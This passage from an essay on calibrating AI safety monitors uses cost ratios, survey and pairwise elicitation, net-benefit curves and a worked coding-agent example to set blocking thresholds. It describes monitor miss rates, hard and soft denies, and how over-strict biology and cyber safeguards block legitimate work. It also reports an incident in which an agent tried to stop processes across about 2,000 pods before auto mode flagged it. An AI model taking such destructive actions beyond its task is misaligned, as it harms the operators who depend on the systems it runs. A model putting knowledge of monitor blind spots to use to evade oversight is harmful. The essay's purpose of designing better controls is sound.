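The ratio of error counts depends on the base rate and the quality of the monitor, neither of which affects how bad an error is. When a miss is 500 times as bad as a false positive (R = 500), the best setting for Ulvila and Gaffney's intrusion detector produces only about eight false positives per miss, because the detector rarely flags harmless sessions. An operator who insisted on 500 false positives per miss would have to make the detector far too strict.

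Lawyers make the same mistake with William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many take it to mean that jurors should convict only if they are at least 91% sure. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) shows that this threshold will not generally produce ten wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction. To avoid this confusion, a team that asks stakeholders for "a ratio of 10 to 1" should always say what the numbers count.

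A stakeholder's cost ratio is the largest number of extra false positives they would accept to prevent one more miss. If that number is 100, a miss is 100 times as bad to them as a false positive, regardless of how many errors the control makes in total.

### Surveys built on scenarios

A survey can reach people who would never be invited to meet a control's designers. In an experiment published in 2022, 575 Americans read about a tool that predicts reoffending and chose a cost ratio for it. The researchers randomly varied the seriousness of the offence and the stage of the criminal process at which officials would use the prediction.

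Most people preferred false positives to misses, but they accepted fewer false positives than existing risk tools allow. The officials and experts who set those tools' ratios were apparently stricter than the public would be. How many false positives people accepted depended on the seriousness of the offence, so a single ratio would not represent their views. A survey about agent controls would likewise need separate scenarios for a lost scratch file and a leaked customer database.

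People's skill with numbers also influenced the ratio they chose. Two people with the same values may give different answers if one of them misreads the question. Stating the errors as whole numbers of events and checking that people understand them should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

### Choosing between pairs of error tables

People often find it easier to say which of two outcomes they prefer than how much they prefer it. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) uses this to find a cost ratio without asking for one. A person sees two error tables, each showing the correct and incorrect decisions a classifier would make at one threshold, and says which is better.

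The method relies on a simple pattern. Someone with a fixed cost ratio has one favourite threshold, and likes the results less the further the threshold moves from it in either direction. The version for a single cost ratio works as follows:

1. Start with the full range of thresholds, from 0 to 1, and take five evenly spaced points: the two ends, the middle and the two quarter points.
2. Ask the person to compare the error table at each point with the table at the next, which takes four questions.
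3. Find the point where the person's preference stops rising and starts to fall, and keep the half of the range around it.
4. Repeat until the range is narrow enough, then take its midpoint t. The cost ratio is (1 − t) / t.

Each round halves the range, so the number of questions grows only logarithmically with the required precision. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method based on such comparisons can improve on that rate. They also show that the result stays close to the true ratio if people answer wrongly only when two tables are almost equally good. But they tested the method with simulated answers, and real people also misread tables or get tired.

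In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tried the method on ten people aged 25 to 28, half of whom knew nothing about machine learning. The participants compared classifiers for diagnosing breast cancer, using diagrams that showed the results for 100 patients. Each person's ratio was calculated from their answers to five rounds of four questions. The participants then answered 15 more questions on random pairs of classifiers, and the researchers checked how often the ratio predicted the answer.

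| Participants | Cost ratio implied by their choices | Agreement with 15 later choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 and 2.0 | 87% and 73% |
| 6 | 6.1 to 7.0 | 87% to 100% |
| 2 | 31 | 87% and 100% |

All ten participants could say that a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, but when asked how much worse, none could give a number with full confidence. That is good evidence against relying on a direct question, although people may also have been unsure of the choices they made between tables. The high agreement figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge. Some random pairs of tables probably had an obvious winner for anyone who thought misses were worse.

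Participants in the trial wanted to see error rates as well as counts, and a description of the financial and emotional consequences of each error. After a few rounds they tended to ignore the bar charts and look only at the flow charts, so one diagram would have been enough.

For agent controls, the bigger difficulty is that the method searches evenly across thresholds, while high cost ratios all correspond to thresholds near zero. After five rounds, the remaining range is about three percentage points wide, so the two participants with a ratio of 31 could have had true ratios anywhere from about 20 to 63. The procedure could not have returned a ratio above 63, so it would have given the same answer for someone with a ratio of 1,000 as for someone with a ratio of 100,000. Finding a threshold near 0.01% would take about 14 rounds, or 56 questions. A table of 100 cases is also useless when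 only one action in 10,000 is harmful, because the harmful column would usually be empty.

A team could fix both problems by searching across ratios spaced by a constant factor, instead of across thresholds, and by using larger counts. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) adds costs that don't appear in an error table, which for a safety control might include the time and computation each check takes. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier* (2026), which deals with how cautious a classifier should be when it is unsure, proposes showing people individual cases, but the procedure has not yet been tested on real users.

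### Trading false alarms for extra catches

Doctors face the same trade-off in screening, where a more sensitive test finds more disease but leads to more unnecessary procedures for healthy people. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) measured how many more unnecessary procedures people would accept to find more disease. It used a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people repeatedly choose between two options with different features.

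The participants, 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals, chose between a standard scan for bowel cancer and an enhanced one that would find one more cancer in every 5,000 people screened. The enhanced scan also gave more false positives, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy with a 1 in 500 risk of perforating the bowel. The number of additional false positives ranged from none to 4,250 across the questions. The largest number a person would accept gave their cost ratio.

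| Group | Extra false positives accepted per extra cancer found (median) | Extra false positives accepted per extra polyp found (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,250 | 22 |
| Professionals | 1,250 | 6 |
| Both, weighted equally | 2,250 | 6 |

Several details of this study are worth copying. The researchers asked one question twice to test whether people answered consistently. In another, they offered a scan that was better in every respect, so anyone who turned it down had probably misunderstood. They excluded three patients who could not complete the survey.

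A quarter of the participants chose the enhanced scan for cancer however many false positives it gave. These "non-traders" made up 38% of the patients but only 6% of the professionals. A refusal to trade may be sincere, or the person may have stopped thinking about the false positives. The researchers showed anyone who accepted the worst offer more slides about the harm from false positives, and about a third of those people then agreed to trade. Most of the others still refused, so the patients' median of 4,250, the highest number on offer, may understate what some patients would accept.

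The difference between the cancer and polyp ratios should be interpreted with more caution. On average, people accepted a 45-point drop in the share of healthy people correctly cleared to find more cancers, and a 15-point drop to find more polyps. These drops differ by a factor of 3, but the implied ratios differ by a factor of 375 because polyps were 125 times as common as cancers in the survey. Participants saw the counts as well as the percentages, so they may have meant what the ratios imply. But if they were reacting mainly to the percentages, a different base rate in the question would have produced a very different ratio. A team can test for this by repeating the same trade at another scale.

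Another way to value a more accurate test is to ask people what they would pay for it, but a quarter of Boone's participants declined to name a price.

### Net benefit across a range of ratios

Another medical method reduces the need for a single agreed ratio. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, start from the risk at which a patient would choose treatment. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

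Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest finding the threshold risk by counting up from a very low risk and down from a very high one until the doctor is unsure whether to do a biopsy. A doctor can also say how many biopsies would be worth doing to find one cancer. If the answer is ten, nine biopsies are unnecessary for each one that finds cancer, so the cost ratio R is 9. These answers already reflect how well treatment works. A team that asks a similar question about blocking should therefore not correct the resulting threshold again for blocks that fail to prevent harm.

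The team can then calculate the net benefit of a control at any ratio:

net benefit = b × recall − (1 − b) × false positive rate / R

The first term is the share of all actions that are harmful and caught. The second is the share that are wrongly blocked, divided by R to convert false positives into catches. A result of zero means the control is no better than having none. Suppose 10% of men have a serious cancer, and a test finds 40% of those cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. At R = 9, its net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9, or 0.03. Using the test is as good as finding three cancers in every 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Giving everyone a biopsy would have a net benefit of zero at that ratio.

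The next table shows the formula's scores for the two published settings of Claude Code's monitor, measured in net catches per million checked actions. At an assumed rate of one harmful action in 10,000, the highest possible score is 100.

| R | No control | Full pipeline | First stage alone | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −317 | −8,406 | −99,890 |
| 100 | 0 | 43 | −757 | −9,899 |
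| 1,000 | 0 | 79 | 8 | −900 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 82.6 | 84.9 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 83.0 | 92.6 | 90.0 |

Each row shows which policy is best for a person with that ratio, and by how much. At R = 10,000, using the first stage alone is better than the full pipeline by the equivalent of only about two catches per million actions. At R = 100, the full pipeline is better by the equivalent of 800 catches. People who can't agree on R may therefore agree to rule out using the first stage alone, because it could be much worse than the full pipeline but only slightly better.

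Because the exchange rate between errors is subjective, *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* recommends plotting net benefit over a range of reasonable rates. Vickers and colleagues recommend a test if it has the highest net benefit across that range. Someone must still decide which rates are reasonable, and leaving out an inconvenient one can change the result.

### A worked elicitation for a coding agent

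Suppose a company runs a coding agent that maintains an online shop, and a developer, the security lead and a representative of the shop's customers help to set the agent's safety control. Their answers below are invented, but the procedure combines the better features of the methods above.

The team first describes a specific harm and a specific false positive. Here the harm is that the agent publishes a file with the names, addresses and order histories of 500 customers, and outsiders copy it before anyone takes it down. The false positive is that the control blocks a harmless command, which delays the developer by one minute on average. If the team asked only about "a harmful action", each person might imagine something different. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions in three roles, and it called 87 of them safe as the pragmatic reviewer but 45 as the cautious one.

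The facilitator then asks each person to choose between two controls. In 10,000 actions, control A blocks no harmless actions but allows one leak. Control B stops the leak but also blocks 100 harmless actions. The facilitator raises the number of blocked harmless actions if the person chooses B and lowers it if they choose A, in steps that start large and get smaller.

| Harmless actions blocked to stop one leak | Developer | Security lead | Customers' representative |
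|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | B | – | – |
| 30 | B | – | – |
| 55 | B | – | – |
| 100 | A | B | B |
| 300 | – | B | – |
| 550 | – | B | – |
| 1,000 | – | A | B |
| 3,000 | – | – | B |
| 5,500 | – | – | B |
| 9,999 | – | – | A |
| **Range of R** | 55 to 100 | 550 to 1,000 | 5,500 to 9,999 |
| **Middle of the range** | 74 | 740 | 7,400 |
| **Blocking threshold** | 1.33% | 0.135% | 0.0135% |

The midpoint of each range is the geometric mean of its two ends, which suits a multiplicative scale. Four questions were enough for the developer and the security lead. The representative had chosen B every time, so the facilitator asked a fifth question to find out whether any number of blocked harmless actions would be too many. The representative rejected blocking all 9,999, which shows that they are willing to trade false positives against false negatives.

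To check consistency, the facilitator asks for the same judgment in another form, preferably on another day. The developer's range of 55 to 100 implies a threshold between 1.0% and 1.8%, so the developer should want to block an upload with a 3% chance of leaking the file and allow one with a 0.5% chance. If the developer would let the 3% upload run, that implies a ratio below about 32, which contradicts the earlier answers. The facilitator should then show the developer both answers and ask which is closer to what they meant, instead of averaging them.

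Percentages would be too small to mean much to the representative, so the facilitator could instead say that one in 2,000 uploads of a certain kind leaks the file, and ask whether the control should block all uploads of that kind. The answer should be yes at one in 2,000 and no at one in 50,000.

The facilitator can also change the scale by offering ten leaks against 1,000 false blocks in 100,000 actions. This is the same trade as one leak against 100 false blocks in 10,000, so the answers should match. To identify anyone who has misread the question, the facilitator can include a pair in which one control blocks more harmless actions than the other but stops no more leaks. Starting some people at a different number would show whether the first number they heard influenced their answers.

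### When the answers differ by a factor of 100

The representative's ratio is 100 times the developer's. Before anyone proposes a compromise, the team should find out what each person counted. If a false block costs one minute, the developer's ratio implies that a leak costs just over an hour, perhaps the time needed to take the file down. The security lead's ratio implies about 12 hours, which might cover the investigation. The representative's implies about 123 hours, or about 15 minutes for each of the 500 customers.

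If each person counted only their own group's losses, their estimates don't conflict. The total harm is the sum of the three amounts, so R is about 8,200, and averaging them or taking a vote would be wrong. If all three were estimating the harm to everyone, they disagree about the facts, and adding the amounts would count the same harm three times. They should look for evidence, such as what customers lost in similar leaks. If they still can't agree and find the three estimates equally plausible, they should average the estimated costs, which makes R about 2,700.

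The choice of control may not depend on the answer. If one action in 10,000 leaks such a file, and Claude Code's published error rates for overeager actions apply, the full pipeline is best for any ratio between about 48 and 7,800, a range that includes all three people's middle estimates. At 8,200 the first stage alone would be better, but only by about half a catch per million actions. The team could choose the full pipeline without resolving the disagreement.

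The same disagreement matters more if leaks are more common. At a rate of one in 1,000, the full pipeline is best for ratios between 4.8 and 780. That range still includes the developer's ratio and, narrowly, the security lead's, but the representative's is higher, which favors using the first stage alone. In a million actions, that stricter setting would block about 81,000 more harmless actions and stop 104 more leaks. Choosing it would lose the equivalent of about 73,000 minutes if the developer's ratio is right, while rejecting it would lose about 689,000 if the representative's is right. The stricter setting is the better choice if the team considers the three estimates of total harm equally plausible. The highest estimate largely determines this result, so the team should examine it most closely.

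#### Whose answer should count

In Philadelphia, officials chose the ratio for both the people the forecast would wrongly flag and the people who might be killed. A department has to choose some ratio, but its staff did not bear the full harm of either kind of error. Boone's patients faced both missed cancers and unnecessary colonoscopies themselves, which is a good reason to take their answers seriously even though the professionals knew more about the procedures.

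Different people usually bear the two kinds of error in agent controls. Customers lose little from a stricter control and the developer loses little from a looser one, so each has a reason to exaggerate the harm from the error it bears. A simple vote would let the group with more seats at the meeting shift its losses onto the other.

It is better to ask each person about the costs they bear or understand. The developer knows best how long a false block takes, the security lead knows what an investigation involves, and the representative can explain what happens to customers whose data leaks. The team can check each answer against records and calculate R from these costs. This counts the customers' losses in full without letting the representative decide how much the developer's time is worth. If some losses can't be measured in time or money, each person could also choose a ratio as if they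 had an equal chance of being the developer or one of the customers.

When stakeholders disagree about values, someone still has to choose the ratio. That person should be accountable to the outsiders as well as to the operator, and should record the range of answers alongside the chosen ratio so that later readers know that people disagreed.

#### Acting where people agree

If the monitor gives reliable probabilities, the team can limit the dispute to some of the actions. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate*, use a similar idea for donated kidneys. Their system recommends whether to offer a kidney to patients in the usual order or to seek a faster match out of order, which may save the organ but passes over people higher on the list. They treat a kidney that may go to waste as twice as bad as an unnecessary departure from the list. The system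 gives a recommendation only if the same choice is better under this weighting at every probability in its margin of error. It gave one in 93.5% of 21,574 test cases and deferred the rest for further review.

Pollack and colleagues apply this rule to uncertainty about probabilities, but it also works for disagreement about costs. In the coding example, all three people would block an action with at least a 1.33% chance of causing the leak, and all three would allow one with a chance below 0.0135%. They disagree only about the actions in between. The control could send those to a reviewer if the reviewer catches enough of the leaks to justify the time. If too many actions fall in the disputed range, the team will have to narrow the range of ratios or improve the monitor.

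Letting each user choose a ratio would avoid the argument, but users may not want to choose, and customers would have no say. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight clinicians tested an AI aid that marks brief disturbances in sleep recordings. Four wanted it to raise fewer alarms, but six opposed a slider for adjusting its threshold. The researchers suggest offering two or three vetted presets instead. For an agent control, the team could choose presets within the range its stakeholders accept.

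The team should expect people's answers to change after a real incident. In six experiments with 3,484 American adults, people accepted the trade-off between wrongful and missed punishment more readily in principle than after errors had occurred. A customers' representative who accepted one leak in exchange for fewer false blocks may feel differently when the leak happens, as may a developer after a week of false blocks. The team could include a vivid description of each error in the original questions, then repeat the questions on a fixed date rather than just after an incident. If the ratio has changed, the team should ask whether people have learned something new about the consequences of each error or are reacting to the most recent one.

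## Severe and irreversible harms

The three people in the online shop example priced one specific leak. The same agent might also delete a scratch file, or the production database with the shop's live orders. The two deletions may be equally likely to be mistakes, but they need different thresholds because losing the scratch file would set the shop back five minutes, while losing the database could set it back weeks.

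### A threshold for each level of severity

The rule of blocking at a probability of 1 / (1 + R) still works if R depends on the action:

R for an action = cost of allowing it if it is harmful / cost of blocking it if it is benign

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 deletions, each with a 1% chance of being a mistake, and a false block wastes one minute. Allowing a mistaken deletion wastes 5 minutes for a scratch file, 294 minutes for a shared branch (the 4.9 hours from the earlier example) and 2,400 minutes for production data.

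| Deletion | Number | Mistakes | Threshold | Minutes lost if all are allowed | Minutes lost if all are blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch file | 9,000 | 90 | 16.7% | 450 | 8,910 |
| Shared branch | 900 | 9 | 0.34% | 2,646 | 891 |
| Production data | 100 | 1 | 0.042% | 2,400 | 99 |

With three thresholds, the control allows the scratch-file deletions and blocks the rest, for a total loss of 24 hours. A team that used a single ratio, based on the average loss from the 100 mistakes, would set the threshold at 1.8%. The control would then allow everything, including the production deletions, and the team would lose about 92 hours. If it used the production ratio for everything, the team would lose 165 hours, nine tenths of them to blocked scratch-file deletions.

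Choosing the right threshold requires knowing how much damage a command could do, which the type of command often doesn't reveal. Stopping one process is routine, but Anthropic reports an internal incident in which an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a cluster runs software, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. By default, it treats any machine with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive. Operators can list the actual sensitive targets instead, but they may leave out something important.

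If one action could cause several kinds of harm, the team can multiply each harm's probability by its severity and add the results. Suppose a command has a 1% chance of deleting a scratch file, which would lose 5 minutes of work, and a 0.1% chance of deleting production data, which would lose 2,400 minutes. Allowing the command loses an average of 0.05 + 2.4 = 2.45 minutes, and blocking it loses about one. The control should block it, almost entirely because of the risk to production data.

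The time lost to a false positive also varies. During an outage, wrongly blocking a database repair might waste an hour instead of a minute. R for production data then falls from 2,400 to 40, and the threshold rises to 2.4%.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar policy without numbers. Auto-review can approve low-risk actions without interrupting the user, but can approve high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation. This fits the rule, because a clear instruction makes the action less likely to be a mistake. An order to delete a named database, for example, might lower the probability of a mistake from 5% to 0.01%, which is below the 0.042% threshold.

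### Bans as very high prices

As R rises, the threshold approaches zero. A categorical ban treats R as so high that no realistic probability of harm is low enough to allow the action.

Claude Code's auto mode has bans, called hard denies, that neither exceptions nor user approval can clear. Anthropic's configuration guide contrasts them with soft denies, which cover destructive actions such as force-pushes. Operators can write exceptions to a soft deny, and a user can clear one by asking for the exact action. The built-in hard deny bans sending code or secrets to outside destinations, but an operator who replaces the default list instead of adding to it discards this rule. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a separate deny list, which administrators control and which applies before the monitor evaluates the action.

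A hard deny takes the decision away from the user, but the monitor still has to judge whether an action falls under the ban. It may mistake a company server for an outside one, or the reverse. The ban also has to be narrow, because no action is certain to be harmless and a threshold of zero for all actions would block everything.

A ban also implies a judgment about how much worse a leak is than a needless block. If one in 5,000 uploads to unlisted destinations is a leak, banning all of them is worthwhile only if a leak is at least about 5,000 times as harmful as a needless block. The ban is easier to justify when needless blocks do little harm, for instance because the operator can add a legitimate destination to the trusted list once. Ignoring the user's approval also makes sense when someone else would suffer, because a developer's consent doesn't make a leak of customers' records any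 less harmful to the customers.

Anthropic advises reviewing high-stakes infrastructure changes by hand, but people must review carefully for this to be better than relying on the monitor. Suppose one change in 1,000 would do 1,000 hours of damage. Allowing every change would then lose an average of 60 minutes per change. A monitor that misses 17% of the harmful changes reduces the average loss to about 10 minutes. A person who spends five minutes on each change and catches 95% of the harmful ones reduces it to 8 minutes, including review time. A person who spends 15 seconds and catches 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's paid testers, reduces it only to 52 minutes. If each harmful change did less than about 700 hours of damage, the monitor would do better than even the careful reviewer.

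### How often biology and cyber safeguards block legitimate work

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to block almost all biology queries when it launched Claude Fable 5, knowing that this would cause many false positives. The safeguard passes blocked requests to Opus 5, a less capable model, so a false positive usually means a weaker answer instead of none. It checks requests, answers and agents' work, and like other safety controls, it produces both false positives and false negatives.

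In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the safeguard's rules, consulted experts and retrained the monitor. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. So do some very likely benign requests, which Anthropic blocks as a safety margin.

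Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session than under the previous safeguards. Part of this drop comes from a policy change that now lets users search for software vulnerabilities with the model, but not develop exploits.

Both figures are relative reductions, and Anthropic gives no false positive rate for either safeguard. If the biology safeguard blocked 95% of biology requests at launch, an 85% reduction would leave about 14% blocked; if it blocked 80%, about 12% would still be blocked. Either figure would include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. Anthropic says the new biology monitor still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests (those that could serve good or bad ends), but it gives no miss rate. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards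 can cause "high friction" for some researchers, but it doesn't say how often.

Benchmarks give a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce usefulness. Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, scored 60.9% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The gap between the 5.2 versions on a test of scientific research was only 0.7 points. But these tests contain few of the tasks that virologists or penetration testers routinely do.

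### The argument from catastrophe

Anthropic justified its near-total block on biology by saying that misuse could be catastrophic. A stronger form of this argument holds that false positives don't matter at all when a catastrophe is possible. It has three premises:

1. A missed request could lead to a catastrophe of unlimited cost.
2. Blocking the request prevents the catastrophe.
3. Blocking harmless work costs only time and convenience.

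If all three were true, the control should block every request with any chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Anthropic did not go that far. It released Fable 5 instead of delaying it for weeks or months to improve the safeguards, and later relaxed those safeguards.

Treating the loss from a catastrophe as infinite makes the calculation useless, because any chance of a catastrophe, however small, then makes the expected loss infinite. Blocking everything still leaves some chance of a catastrophe by other means, so blocking and allowing would both have an infinite expected loss, and comparing their expected losses would give no reason to prefer either.

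A very large finite cost avoids this problem and still justifies a strict safeguard. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10 million people and a team values each life at $10 million, for a total of $100 trillion. A safeguard that wrongly blocks 100 million requests a year, at a cost of $1 each, is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than one in a million.

False positives still matter when the team decides exactly which requests to block. If 85 million of those blocks concerned lab results and symptoms, allowing the requests would save $85 million a year. That would be the right choice unless it raised the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 0.85 in a million, which seems unlikely for such questions.

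#### Whether blocking prevents the harm

A block does little good if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic assessed Fable 5 and found that it could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable elsewhere, which supports a strict block for now. The case for the block will weaken if a comparable model without safeguards appears. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) points out that many protein-design tools run through interfaces that their providers control, which lets the providers check who is using them. Nobody can make that check when people run a tool on their own machines.

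False positives can also make a catastrophe more likely, by driving legitimate users to unprotected tools or by stopping work that would have prevented harm. Write K for the cost of the catastrophe, p for the chance that allowing a request leads to it, and e for the share of those cases in which blocking would prevent it. Let u be the chance that wrongly blocking a benign request leads to the same catastrophe. Blocking is better when:

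p × e × K > (1 − p) × (C_FP + u × K)

As K grows, the ordinary cost of a false positive, C_FP, becomes negligible, and K cancels out:

p × e > (1 − p) × u

However terrible the catastrophe, the team still has to ask whether blocking makes it more or less likely. Suppose a request has a one in a million chance of leading to catastrophe and blocking works half the time. Blocking then lowers the risk by one in two million. If one false block in 100 sends a user to an unprotected tool, where the chance of catastrophe is one in 100,000, false blocking adds a risk of one in 10 million, so the control should block. If one false block in ten sends a user there, the added risk is one in a million, and blocking makes the catastrophe more likely.

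A false positive could easily lead to severe harm with a coding agent, because a developer who responds by switching off the control exposes everything the agent can reach. This is less likely in biology, where someone who takes a blocked question about lab results to another chatbot will not cause a pandemic.

#### Blocked work that makes people safer

In biology and cybersecurity, most of u is probably the protective work that doesn't get done. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Someone who finds a software vulnerability can fix it before an attacker uses it. Blocking such work could lead to deaths, so false positives cause more than inconvenience in these fields, which is where people most often argue otherwise.

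How much a user loses from a block depends on what they can do instead. If the safeguard sends a vaccine researcher to Opus 5, the researcher loses only the difference in capability between the two models, which may be small for a literature review and large for designing a new molecule.

#### When the probabilities are too uncertain

The best defence of a fixed rule is that nobody can estimate p, e or u well enough to base a decision on them, so a team that tries will give a guess more authority than it deserves. This argument applies even if the possible harm is finite.

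In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic decides whether a model has reached a new risk category by "vibes", and asks what result would have triggered the next biology threshold. In one exercise in Anthropic's report, which involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. This is useful evidence of how much the model helps a team, but not of how many people would try to build a weapon or how many would succeed.

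Small changes in such guesses can overturn a calculation. Suppose a team thinks the chance that a type of request leads to catastrophe is equally likely to be one in a billion, one in 10 million or one in 100,000. The average is about one in 300,000, and nearly all of it comes from the highest guess. Someone impatient to launch could call that guess alarmist and drop it, which would cut the estimate by a factor of 67. A fixed rule is harder to weaken in this way, and outsiders can more easily check whether the company follows it.

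Irreversibility also favours starting with strict controls, because a company can relax an over-strict block within weeks, as Anthropic did, but cannot undo a pandemic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separately assesses reversible and irreversible catastrophic threats from misaligned models.

But someone has to decide what the fixed rule covers. Including virology but not lab results reflects a rough judgment about p, even if no one writes down a number. A calculation can help by giving a break-even point, such as the one-in-a-million yearly chance above. People who can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe may still agree on whether it is above or below that point. If they can't agree and the harm would be irreversible, a strict rule with a fixed review date is the safer choice.

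### Harms that people refuse to trade

Some people object to pricing on moral grounds. They hold that a company must not expose outsiders to serious harm, however much time that saves its users. Customers whose records leak never agreed to the risk, and they gain little from fewer false blocks.

Yet every setting short of a total block accepts some chance of such harm. An operator whose monitor misses 5.7% of leaks, as Claude Code's did on Anthropic's synthetic cases, has accepted that some leaks may get through to keep the agent working. An operator that refuses to state a ratio for weighing missed leaks against false alarms has still made that choice, but customers will find it harder to challenge.

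Defenders of the moral view can reply that imposing a small risk differs from knowingly allowing a harm. A driver may accept a small chance of hitting someone, but may not run a person over to save time. On this view, a threshold is acceptable only for doubtful cases, and a control must stop every leak it recognises, whatever the user wants, much as hard denies do.

The distinction is less reassuring for a company that runs agents on a large scale. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking someone's records, 100 million actions will cause 100 leaks on average. Although the company never knowingly allows a leak, it can predict the harm almost as well as if it had chosen it. The moral view may still affect which benefits count. For example, a team could refuse to weigh developers' saved minutes against a stranger's injury, but agree to weigh the benefit to patients whom a blocked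 researcher would have helped.

### Sorting users by who they are

A company can reduce both errors by finding out who is asking. Suppose a monitor estimates that a virology request has a 1% chance of misuse, based on a general population in which one such request in 10,000 is harmful. If the rate among verified researchers is one in a million, the odds fall by a factor of 100, and the same request from a verified researcher has about a 0.01% chance of misuse. At R = 1,000, the threshold is 0.1%, so the control should block the request from a general user and allow it from a verified researcher.

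Verified users might also do more damage, since a trained virologist could succeed where an amateur would fail. If that made a miss ten times as harmful, the threshold would fall to 0.01% and the verified researcher's request would be borderline. The misuse rate among researchers also isn't zero. A legitimate scientist and someone seeking a weapon could ask many of the same questions, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

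Sorting also raises the misuse rate in the general population. Suppose general users make 100,000 virology requests, ten of them harmful. If the researchers behind 90,000 of the harmless requests move to a verified programme, the remaining 10,000 requests still include the ten harmful ones, and the misuse rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The general safeguard should then become stricter, but there will be far fewer legitimate researchers for it to block.

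Anthropic now sells its most capable model on this basis. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divides security work into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
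|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, validating vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

The checks get stricter as the possible damage grows. Individuals show a government photo ID. Organisations that want Red Team Access must confirm that they run background checks and control their own devices, which makes it harder for an attacker to misuse an approved account. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government. Every tier bans some activities, including extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

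Access for biologists has developed more slowly. In August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, biology and chemistry researchers could use only the Opus models, and the company had just enrolled the first participants in a programme for Mythos. By November, Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI limits its life science programme to selected institutions and considers their biosafety and security controls. Its *Trusted access for biology research* requires customers to guarantee that their application is accurate.

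A signed guarantee won't stop someone who is determined to lie. *Know Your Scientist* proposes that research institutions vouch for their members, that providers also monitor what approved users do, and that institutions face consequences for negligent oversight. These measures would make fraud harder, but they could shut out competent researchers who have no institution. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends matching restrictions to each tool's risk and keeping access equitable, which would at least spare those researchers heavy checks on low-risk tools.

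Verification also produces false positives and misses, and each can affect hundreds of later requests. A small penetration-testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least a year of business registration and two certified testers to get Red Team Access, so a six-month-old firm with excellent staff would not qualify by that route. Anthropic aims to decide these applications within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. It reduces the harm from slow or mistaken decisions by granting a lower tier to applicants who qualify for one while it reviews the rest of their application, and by letting rejected applicants reapply after seven days. The safeguards may still block some of the work that an approved user's tier allows.
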